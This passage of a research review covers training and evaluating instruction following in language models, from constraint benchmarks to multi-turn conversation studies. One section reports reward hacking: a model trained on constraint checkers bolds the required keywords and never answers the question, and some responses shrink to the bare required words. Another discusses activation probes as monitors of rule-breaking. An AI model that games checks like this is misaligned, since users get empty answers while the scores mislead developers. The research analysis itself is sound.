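GRPO scored higher in every comparison, but it led by 9 or 10 points on IFEval and only 1 to 3 on IFBench. None of these runs came near the 44.6 of the best Tulu model, so the choice of method can't account for most of that model's gain. The comparison also left out supervised tuning on responses that had passed the checks, which the same programs could have supplied, so the study doesn't show how much a model could learn about constraints from good pairs alone.

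Instruction tuning was not necessary either. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.1 on IFBench and Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7. Tulu 3, built on the same Llama base model, had scored 44.6, and Qwen's released instruct version 45.9. The team gave the base models a template with an instruction to reason before answering, and credits that reasoning for the better results on new constraints. The base models scored slightly lower than the tuned models on IFEval.

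### Keeping the rule and neglecting the task

Training the Tulu model on constraints raised its scores for following them but made its answers worse. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. When Pyatkin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rate responses to the benchmark prompts with the constraints removed, the model from before this training scored higher. After constraint training, the Qwen base model did very poorly on ordinary requests, winning 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and solving 15.3% of the maths problems in GSM8K.

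One training prompt asked by how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response had to use the word "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords, highlight at least six sections and contain at least 972 words. The model repeatedly wrote the five keywords in bold and never mentioned the flowers. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward in a way the developer didn't intend. The program checked only the constraints, so answering the question earned no extra reward.

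The team tried to fix this with a second model that scores the general quality of a response. If the checking program gave a response any reward, the team added 1 when its quality score was above 7 and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but IFEval fell to 86.1 and IFBench to 30. On IFBench, the model kept less than 5 of the 19 points it had gained, so Pyatkin and colleagues' description of it as slightly worse at following instructions is fair only for IFEval.

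Rewarding the content directly may work better. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which the model drafts a document from an outline. Each section has its own constraints, such as writing in German or using "tournament" at least three times. Other constraints specify what the section must discuss, and a language model judges whether it does. Most of the reward depends on the content, so a list of keywords receives almost no reward.

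They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either IFTrain or their own set, LIFT-Train. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are tests that neither set was designed for.

| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

During training on IFTrain, the median response to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps, and to 18 after 390. Some responses contained only the required words. Training on LIFT-Train didn't have this effect, even in a version without outlines whose prompts looked much like IFTrain's. This supports the idea that rewarding content prevents the problem, although the two training sets also differ in their topics.

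Models trained on either set mainly learned the constraints it contained. Training on LIFT-Train nearly doubled the score on its own benchmark but raised scores on the other four by about 1 point or less. The increases of 0.9 points on AdvancedIF and 0.3 points on ComplexBench, which Goldstein and colleagues count as small improvements, are too small to show that the model got better at following constraints in general.

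### Are a few good examples enough?

A thousand well-chosen instruction-response pairs can turn a base model into one that answers requests, but quantity seems to matter more for learning to track constraints. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) compared tuning on full datasets with tuning on the best 10% of the same data, selected in five ways.

Their own method first measures how much an instruction helps a model predict the response. If the response has a perplexity of 8 on its own and 4 after the instruction, the ratio is 0.5. They then put a candidate example before the instruction. If the ratio falls to 0.4, the example has helped by 0.1. The method selects examples that help with many related but different requests, and skips those too similar to ones already chosen.

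An AI judge preferred the answers of models tuned on the selected 10% of the data to those of models tuned on all of it, and the smaller sets also gave better results on most tests of knowledge. But the full data gave better results on IFEval. With Alpaca-GPT4, a version of the Alpaca data with responses from GPT-4, Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.8 when tuned on the full dataset and 42.4 when tuned on the best of the five subsets. Mistral-7B scored 41.7 and 38.4. With a second dataset, WizardLM, the full data led by only about 1 to 2.5 points, but no subset beat it with either model.

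Han and Huang conclude that following instructions depends more on coverage than on quality. This is plausible because a small set may have no examples of some constraints, and models don't easily learn one constraint from examples of others. But every model was trained for three passes over its data, so the models trained on the full dataset also had ten times as many training steps. The IFEval comparison also doesn't include a model trained on a random 10% of the data, which would show whether the selection methods had removed examples that teach constraints.

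The kind of example matters as well as the number. Raghavendra and colleagues got a higher IFEval score by tuning a model on 100 requests with many constraints than by tuning it on 1,000 general ones.

### Requests that go against habit

Some constraints are difficult because they conflict with what a good response usually looks like. For *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) identified the conventions that annotators follow in common tuning datasets and wrote requests that go against them. The benchmark has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. One asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without a numbered list, bullet points or separate paragraphs. Another asks for three sentences with one, two and three typing errors respectively. A third asks the model to answer ten easy questions and get only five right.

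The team attributes failures on these questions to supervised tuning, which they say leaves models with "cognitive inertia". They also report that models which reason before answering do better, and suggest that reasoning lets a model reconsider its habits. These are some of the English scores for two sizes of Qwen3, each in an instruct version that answers directly and a thinking version that reasons first:

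| Type of request | 235B, direct | 235B, thinking | 30B, direct | 30B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual formatting | 21.7 | 57.9 | 16.0 | 31.3 |
| Deliberate errors in the text | 35.7 | 56.6 | 14.0 | 47.3 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 21.9 | 58.4 | 14.3 | 57.4 |
| Code without comments | 85.4 | 79.7 | 76.4 | 75.6 |
| Questions with no correct option | 34.8 | 5.9 | 27.0 | 11.1 |
| All eight types | 40.3 | 54.2 | 30.4 | 49.2 |

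The evidence doesn't show that supervised tuning in particular causes these failures. Every model in the study is a finished assistant, and most have also been through preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Either stage could have taught the models to prefer tidy lists. Pretraining could also cause some failures, since most published text is spelled correctly and few writers deliberately answer quiz questions wrongly. To find the cause, researchers would need to run the benchmark on checkpoints from each training stage of a model such as Olmo 3.

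One kind of inertia also can't explain the scores, because they vary too much between types. *Inverse IFEval* describes commenting code as a habit that tuning data encourage, yet all four models left the comments out at least three quarters of the time when explicitly asked to. A habit from tuning can therefore be easy to override with an explicit request.

Reasoning made the models much worse on questions with no correct option. One asks how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days if one assembles 36 a day and the other 40. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The model is supposed to point out the mistake. Reinforcement learning on problems that always have a correct answer might teach a model to pick an option regardless, in which case the habit would come from a later stage of training than instruction tuning. But this type of question is an odd test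 of following instructions, because the model passes by declining to do exactly what the user asked.

### Does the model register that it will break a rule?

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, looked for a difference in released instruct models' activations between responses that will keep a rule and those that will break it. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, on the activations to predict before the first word of the response whether the model would comply. If the activations did differ, developers could catch failures before the user sees them.

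The probe worked on tasks it hadn't seen if it had been trained on the same kind of constraint, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. For example, a probe trained on résumés and jokes with a required keyword could help predict whether a model would include a required keyword in a letter. On kinds of constraint it hadn't seen, the probe did little better than chance. Shifting the activations in the direction linked to success made the models comply slightly more often, so that direction has some influence on the response.

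These results suggest that the models have separate signals for different constraints and no general signal that a rule is about to be broken. Sun and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned Llama models supports this, since different requirements mostly depended on different neurons. A monitor built on such signals would need examples of every kind of constraint it was meant to cover.

The model's uncertainty also isn't a reliable sign that it has broken an instruction. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025) found that existing methods of estimating uncertainty work poorly when a response breaks an instruction subtly. Estimates based on the model's activations were somewhat better but still inadequate in more complex cases.

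A probe's accuracy also means little without a good baseline. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of prompts with conflicting instructions. The best probe scored 0.97, but surface features of the prompts were enough to score about 0.80.

The baseline mattered even more in Agarwal (2026), *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, which studied constraints learned in training rather than given in the prompt. Agarwal trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Supervised tuning used the model's own recipes for 900 dishes, after a program had replaced these ingredients, and the prompts never mentioned the ban. Other copies of the model were trained through GRPO, with a reward for leaving the ingredients out. The table gives results on 100 new dishes.

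| Measure | Before training | After supervised tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists none of the five when asked what it would use | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Lists at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Banned ingredients it names as ones it avoids (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Both methods taught the model to leave out the banned ingredients, but not to apply that rule only to itself. It also stopped mentioning butter when describing what a professional chef would do. The reward penalised naming the ingredients in any context, and the supervised examples never showed a context where naming them was correct. Adding 20 examples in which the model lists its banned ingredients didn't help it name them later.

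A probe of the model's activations predicted with 83.8% accuracy which ingredients the model would leave out of a recipe. That is only 6.4 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient, which was right 77.4% of the time. The model's own list of what it would use predicted its recipes more accurately, at 87.8%. So the model could describe what it would cook, but it could not state the rule behind it. Part of that failure follows directly from the training, because naming a banned ingredient means writing a word the model has learned to avoid.

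### Recent scores

In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page now lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

Current models meet these constraints far more often, but it's harder to say whether they have become better at unfamiliar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues published the 58 constraints along with the programs that check them, so developers have had time to train on similar rules, as they did with IFEval. No prompt in the benchmark has more than two constraints, so it only partly tests whether a model can keep track of a request with a lot going on, which is how Ai2, the institute that created it, describes its purpose.

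LIFT-Bench, the test that goes with LIFT-Train, has tasks with up to 80 constraints. Goldstein and colleagues ran 17 models on it, including several from 2026. A score is the weighted share of constraints met, so a model can score well without meeting all of them. In the *structured* tasks, each constraint applies to one section of an outline. The *flat* tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole response.

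| Model | Structured | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strongest models score close to the maximum on structured tasks, and constraints elsewhere in the document barely lower their scores. When a section's own constraints stayed the same but more were added to the rest of the document, GPT-5.5's score for that section fell by about 1.5% per step and Kimi K3's by 0.4%. The score of GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, fell by 5.5%.

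The flat tasks look harder, although they have far fewer constraints. No model scored above 0.85 on either set. It may be difficult to apply a rule throughout a long response, but some of the lost points may come from flaws in the tasks or the scoring. GPT-5 nano did as well as GPT-5.5 on these tasks and better than Claude Fable 5, which would be strange if they measured only the ability to follow constraints. The software that generates the tasks doesn't check all the constraints for contradictions, and conflicts are more likely when every constraint applies to the same text. The judge also had an F1 score of only 0.73 against human ratings, where 1 would be complete agreement.

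Even with the high scores on structured tasks, many documents contain at least one mistake. If GPT-5.5 met each of 20 constraints independently 96% of the time, it would meet all 20 in 44% of documents.

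## Does training on single exchanges carry over to long conversations?

To be consistent over a conversation, a model should keep following earlier instructions. If a user asks for British spelling in the first message, the model should still use it in the eighth. When the user adds new information, such as that the text is for children, the model should revise whatever that affects. It also shouldn't contradict itself by recommending a method in one answer and warning against it in the next.

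Most tuning data give a model little practice at long conversations. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) note in *TURNWISE* that open datasets consist mainly of single exchanges, and that developers who add conversations haven't systematically studied what they contribute. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) describe the same mismatch between how developers train models and how people use them in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*. Assistants trained mainly on single exchanges can still hold a conversation, so some of the skill must carry over.

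### A request that needs no memory

Graf and colleagues tested the simplest case. They took requests from AlpacaEval and added up to seven related requests before each one. In an invented example, "How do I prune a lemon tree?" might follow questions about watering and feeding citrus trees. Each request makes sense on its own. GPT-4 wrote the answers to the earlier requests, so every model was given the same conversation.

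The model under test answered the last request, and a judge compared its answer with GPT-4's answer to the same request asked alone. The judge also compared the model's answer in conversation with the model's own answer to the request alone, where 50% would mean equal quality. These are the results for Olmo 3 7B:

| Training | Win rate, asked alone | Win rate, in conversation | Preferred to its own answer alone | IFEval | MMLU |
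|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 23.9% | 10.0% | 30.1% | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| With 10,000 synthetic conversations added | 25.1% | 24.1% | 42.9% | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Supervised tuning, then DPO on single exchanges | 42.8% | 37.4% | 35.0% | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| With 20,000 synthetic conversations added to the DPO data | 44.7% | 43.4% | 44.2% | 82.8 | 68.0 |

After supervised tuning alone, the model's wins fell by more than half when the request came late in a conversation. Forgetting can't explain this, because the last request contained everything the model needed. The earlier answers didn't set a bad example either, since GPT-4 had written them. Sample exchanges in a prompt can make even an untuned base model answer well, so we might have expected the earlier exchanges to help.

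A likelier explanation is that the model's training included few replies to a fifth or eighth message. The effect of the added conversations supports this. They made up less than half a percent of Olmo 3's 2.15 million tuning prompts, yet they more than doubled the win rate in conversation and barely changed it for requests asked alone. The model could already write the better answers and needed only a little training to give them late in a conversation too.

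To make the synthetic conversations, Graf and colleagues took a real WildChat prompt as the last message and had GPT-4.1 write the earlier ones, either as paraphrases of that prompt or as related questions. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B wrote the answers. Ten thousand of these conversations worked better than the same number from a mixture that included *self-talk*, in which a model plays both the user and the assistant.

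The extra supervised training also lowered scores by 4.6 points on IFEval and 5.3 on MMLU. Graf and colleagues suspect that supervised tuning depends more on the quality of the model that writes the answers than DPO does. Adding conversations to the DPO data caused no such drop, so they recommend either doing that or using a stronger model to write the answers.

The DPO rows also show that training on single exchanges can carry over to conversations. The model's preference data contained no conversations, yet the gap between its two win rates shrank from 13.9 points to 5.4. The direct comparison between the model's own answers improved much less, from 30.1% to 35.0%. That comparison doesn't correct for length, so part of the remaining gap may come from shorter answers in conversation. A model may also sensibly leave out what the conversation has already covered, which could look like an omission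 beside a self-contained answer.

### Revealing a task piece by piece

Real conversations are often harder than this, because users leave out details and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting ordinary test problems into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready, then gives one fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours and must then revise its answer.

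The problems covered six tasks, with about 100 problems per task. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had nothing left to add, and the model's best attempt counted. This gave models an advantage in conversation, since a single message allows only one attempt. Fifteen models from eight families each tried every problem ten times in each setting, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

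In the control, the model received all the pieces at once as a list. If splitting a problem had lost information or made the wording confusing, scores would have fallen here too. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Task | Original request | All pieces in one list | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
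| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, the list kept 95.1% of the original score, while revealing the pieces one at a time lowered it by 39%. The first version of the paper also gives this drop as 35% in a figure caption, but the final version (2026) gives 39% there, which matches the average of its main results. Its introduction still describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative drop of only 28%.

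The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Splitting a problem into just two messages caused a large drop in performance for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Neither model did worse on translation, where each message added two more sentences to translate. The new sentences didn't make the earlier translations wrong, but a new fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

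### Lost ability or lost reliability?

Laban and colleagues ran each problem ten times to find out whether models had become unable to solve it or only less likely to. They defined

aptitude = the 90th percentile of the ten scores

unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

In their example, a model's average on ten problems falls from 90% to 60%. If it now always solves six problems and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60% and its unreliability is zero. If it solves each of nine problems in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90%, but so is its unreliability.

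The results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between a model's good and bad runs on the same problem. Making sampling less random didn't solve this. With randomness at its lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points on the original requests but about 30 in conversation, because one different word early on can change everything that follows.

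These definitions make the loss of ability look small. Four of the six tasks score each answer as right or wrong. On those tasks, by the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten gets full marks for aptitude, even though a user who has the conversation only once will probably get a wrong answer. The split does show that the models can still reach the right answer, which matters for how to fix the problem.

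### Answering too early

The models often attempted a full answer before they had the facts. In the coding and maths conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Models may answer some kinds of problems sooner than others, so the delay might not cause the whole difference. But OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse when their first attempt came in the last fifth than when it came in the fourth. In the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer after the first message.

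Early answers seem to hurt later ones because the model builds on them. Answers grew longer with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a complete request. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer, which suggests that the models were patching their old answers instead of starting again.

Laban and colleagues also tried ending the conversation with a message that repeated every piece. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when given the same list without a conversation before it. Forgetting can't explain the remaining gap, because the last message contained everything the model needed. Warning the model in advance that the user might leave out details raised scores by only about 1%.

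### Is the user part of the problem?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, defend the early answers. Developers train assistants to be helpful and discourage evasive replies, so it makes sense for a model to guess what a typical user would want. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess and just supplies the next fact, which the model may take as approval. Liu and colleagues divide the task into two parts:

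p(response | conversation) = the sum, over possible intentions, of p(response | intention) × p(intention | conversation)

The first factor is the ability to do a clearly stated task, and the second is the ability to work out what the user wants. They argue that the second fails because users leave out information, and that larger models or better training alone can't fix this.

Their remedy is a *mediator*, a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes it to the assistant. Another model first writes rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with successful single requests, using five problems from each task. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks:

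| Model | Original request | One piece per message | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper gives GPT-5.2's first score as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator clearly helps, and other results also suggest that memory isn't the problem. Giving GPT-4o-mini a tool that retrieves facts from earlier in the conversation raised its score only from 53.6 to 56.5, and summarising the conversation raised it to 54.7. Liu and colleagues presented the pieces in a logical order, so a confusing sequence can't explain the drop.

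The theoretical argument is weaker. Information is missing after the first message, but the user has supplied all of it by the last one, as the list control shows. The mediator works from the same conversation, with only some general rules added. One of the printed rules is to collect the facts the user gave and ignore the AI's responses. This suggests that the assistant's earlier answers mislead it, much as Laban and colleagues had concluded. Liu and colleagues also describe the drop as constant across models at about 60%, but 60% is roughly the share of the score the models kept.

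GPT-5.2 lost nearly half its score on this test, but in Graf and colleagues' test its win rate barely changed, from 83.5% on requests given alone to 82.1% in conversation. A model can therefore handle a series of complete requests well and still fail when a single request arrives in pieces.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the drop extends beyond the original tasks to question answering, with and without document retrieval. Llama-3.3-70B led a Gemma model by 5.1 points on complete questions, but the two scored about the same when the details came gradually.

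GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 date from late 2025, so their scores may not hold for today's leading assistants. Laban and colleagues' paper won an award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in April 2026. The award committee, Kamath and colleagues, acknowledged concerns that the paper had used dated models but still considered its conclusions relevant to newer ones. The committee also noted that developers now optimise their models to solve this problem.

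### Could single exchanges teach the habit?

In a dataset of single exchanges, the user's message normally contains everything the assistant needs, and the target response answers it immediately. No example shows the assistant waiting for a later message before answering, so a model may well learn to always answer right away.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, blame standard post-training more generally, because it rewards the quality of the next reply rather than of the whole conversation. But they take this explanation from earlier work and did not test it. All fifteen models in Laban and colleagues' study were released assistants, so the habit could have come from preference tuning, reinforcement learning, or even pretraining, since textbooks rarely leave a question open while the reader waits for more facts. The clearest test would be to reveal problems piece by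 piece to the same model after SFT alone and again after the later stages.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec tested whether supervised tuning can remove the habit. They split maths problems into conversations in which the assistant first says it needs more information or asks for a specific missing fact, and answers only at the end. The wording varies so that the model can't just memorise one phrase. The final answers are the model's own correct answers to the list version, which avoids teaching it a different way of solving problems.

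This supervised tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on maths problems revealed piece by piece from 44.7% to 55.6%. Before the tuning, the model scored 71.5% when given all the facts in one list, so the tuning closed about 40% of the gap. The remaining problem was that the model now answered too rarely.

A second stage of training then used the model as its own teacher:

1. The student copy goes through the conversation and writes its own replies along the way.
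2. The teacher copy, which keeps its original weights, sees all the facts in one list.
3. At each token of the final answer, training brings the student's probabilities for the next token closer to the teacher's.

The table shows the percentage of maths problems solved before and after both stages.

| Model | All pieces in one list, before | One piece per message, before | One piece per message, after |
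|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

The training closed 75% to 100% of the gap without answers from a stronger model. This is good evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that training can't solve the problem. It also suggests that the models already had the ability to do these tasks and mainly lacked a way to use it in conversation.

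As the student, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71.7% when it wrote its own earlier replies in the conversation, but only 60.0% when those replies came from a fixed dataset. Ordinary supervised tuning also takes the earlier replies from a dataset, so adding conversations to the tuning data may not be enough to teach a model to recover from its own mistakes.

The new behaviour also carried over to database queries and tool use, but only after further tuning on 45 to 201 examples from each task. Some of the improvement came from learning the required format. After training, Phi-4 scored 89.0% on tool use, above the 67.3% it scored before training when given all the facts at once. The smallest model lost 7.6 points on the list version of the maths problems. The tests used about 100 problems with a cooperative user. Accuracy was similar in a small trial where the user gave false values and later corrected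 them.

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to reward a model both for correct answers and for holding back when it can't yet answer.

### Conversations written to be consistent

Another way to improve tuning data is to make the conversations more coherent. In *ConsistentChat*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) built about 15,000 conversations around nine patterns, such as solving a problem or teaching a subject. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct first wrote all the user's messages for a conversation, then all the assistant's answers in one pass. The assistant's first answer could therefore take later questions into account, which isn't possible in a real conversation.

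They tuned three base models on this dataset and on equal numbers of conversations from four others. To measure consistency, two AI judges scored from 1 to 10 how well the models kept to a role, a topic and the conversation so far. MT-Eval, a benchmark of conversations with single-turn counterparts, measured the general quality of the answers. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Tuning data | Consistency | MT-Eval, single turn | MT-Eval, conversation |
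|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.87 | 4.86 | 4.38 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 5.48 | 5.66 | 5.78 |
| ShareGPT | 6.52 | 7.40 | 7.60 |
| ChatAlpaca | 6.64 | 7.37 | 7.73 |
| UltraChat | 6.67 | 6.89 | 6.85 |
| ConsistentChat | 6.93 | 7.71 | 7.93 |

Supervised tuning made a large difference in this study, one of the few to compare directly with a base model. The choice of conversations also mattered, since LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chats with many different models, helped much less than the other datasets. The paper reports a 20% to 30% improvement in consistency, but in its tables ConsistentChat leads the second-best dataset by only 3% to 5% for all three base models. The model that wrote the data was also one of the two consistency judges and the only judge for MT-Eval, so it could have favoured its own style.

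The paper also says its data work better than single-turn datasets, but all four alternatives it tests consist of conversations. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a model gains from training on conversations instead of single exchanges.

In a separate test, the team sorted ShareGPT conversations by consistency and tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of 10,000. The model's consistency score was 5.33 after training on the least consistent conversations, 6.55 after a random selection and 6.70 after the most consistent. Avoiding inconsistent conversations therefore mattered much more than selecting the most consistent ones. The model trained on the least consistent set also gave worse answers to single requests, so those conversations may have been poor in other ways.

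The Llama base model scored lower in conversation than on single turns, but the Mistral-7B base model's score rose from 4.41 to 5.71, perhaps because the earlier exchanges served as examples. In the URIAL experiments, examples of single exchanges helped much less with follow-ups. The Llama-3-70B base model's score fell far more on the second turn than the released assistant's did, so some part of post-training helps with follow-ups.

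### Do instructions fade over a conversation?

MT-Eval includes a test of whether a model keeps following earlier instructions. A user gives a task and adds requirements over six messages, then starts a second task and does the same, with the first still in the conversation. Chen, Guan and colleagues ran it on eight tuned models. These are four of them, with scores out of 10:

| Model | Message 1 | Message 6 | Message 7 (new task) | Message 12 |
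|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.62 | 6.38 | 8.73 | 6.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.95 | 6.98 | 8.85 | 6.78 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 8.68 | 6.88 | 8.65 | 6.65 |
| Vicuna 7B | 8.28 | 4.48 | 7.40 | 4.35 |

Scores fell steadily as requirements accumulated, but recovered when the new task began, even though the conversation was longer by then. The three newer models did only slightly worse on the second task than on the first, which suggests that the conversation's length alone did not cause the decline. Vicuna, an older model with only supervised tuning, recovered less fully.

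The accumulation of requirements could produce this pattern even without forgetting, because a model that rarely misses any one requirement can still often miss at least one of six. The copy of Llama-3.1-8B tuned on randomly selected ShareGPT conversations scored no better in the test's single-turn version (6.11) than in conversation (6.69).

There is better evidence that models neglect the middle of a conversation. In Laban and colleagues' summary task, the user supplied new documents with each message, and the summaries had to cite them. By the eighth message, 20% of citations were to documents from that message, but only 8% were to documents from the second or third. Documents from the first message were also cited more often than those from the middle. A model may therefore be more likely to neglect an instruction in the third message than one at the start, though citations are only an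 indirect measure of this.

Quality also falls in conversations based on real questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used patients' own follow-up questions. GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 two turns later, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. However, follow-up questions may be harder than first questions, and these scores don't separate that from the effect of the conversation.

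Graf and colleagues' test does separate them, because the final request is the same however many messages come before it, and requirements don't accumulate. Their models' win rates still declined as conversations grew longer. Training on the synthetic conversations raised the win rate at every length and slowed the decline.
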